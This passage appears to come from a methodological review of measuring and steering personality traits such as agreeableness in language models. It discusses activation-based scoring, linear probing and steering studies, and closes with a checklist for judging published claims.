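Here v is the difference in activity between showing and avoiding the trait, n is the difference between the neutral and avoiding conditions, and s₊ and s₋ are the judge's average scores. If s₋ is 20, s₊ is 95 and c is .9, the trait score is 20 + .9 × 75 = 87.5.

The scores are very stable across versions of the prompts. Over ten versions, Qwen 2.5 7B's agreeableness had a standard deviation of 0.68, compared with 4.21 for the IPIP-NEO-120 on the same 100-point scale. But just having the judge score the model's open-ended replies gave 0.69, so nearly all of the improvement for agreeableness came from replacing the questionnaire with judged replies rather than from reading the activations. Ma and colleagues also limit c to between 0 and 1, which can by itself reduce variation when a model is close to one end. They do not test whether the scores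 predict behaviour, and outsiders cannot use the method on closed models.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found directions in Llama 3.3 70B from its portrayals of 406 fictional characters. The directions separated adjectives that fit a trait from those that did not. Adding a direction to the model's activations changed its answers when it chose among fixed statements, but had little effect on open-ended replies. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, had more success with open-ended replies, perhaps because they searched much more widely for the right steering strength. Their steering beat a strong prompting method in 11 of 14 models.

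Neither study works with facets, but steering could show whether flexibility and altruism can change independently inside a model. A researcher would build a direction for each facet, add one at a time, and measure both facets and both behaviours. Blas and colleagues found that steering one Big Five trait also changed others, in patterns that differ from those in people. If adding the flexibility direction also raised altruism, the researcher could not tell which facet had changed the behaviour.

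### Checklist for a published claim

1. Is the result about a facet or about agreeableness as a whole, and which inventory defines it?
2. Are the rows of the data models, training checkpoints or personas, and is the conclusion about the same thing?
3. How many separate models are there, once repeated answers and close relatives count only once?
4. How reliable are the facet score and the behavioural score across models, and how large a correlation could the study have detected?
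5. Do two different methods agree on which models are high in the facet?
6. Did the model answer the questionnaire and take the behavioural test in separate conversations?
7. Does the sycophancy test include users who are right, and does the harmlessness test include harmless requests?
8. Did people check the scoring, or only other language models?
9. Did the researchers test whether one facet predicts the behaviour better than another, or only whether each correlation is significant?
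10. Did they choose the facets and predictions before seeing the data?
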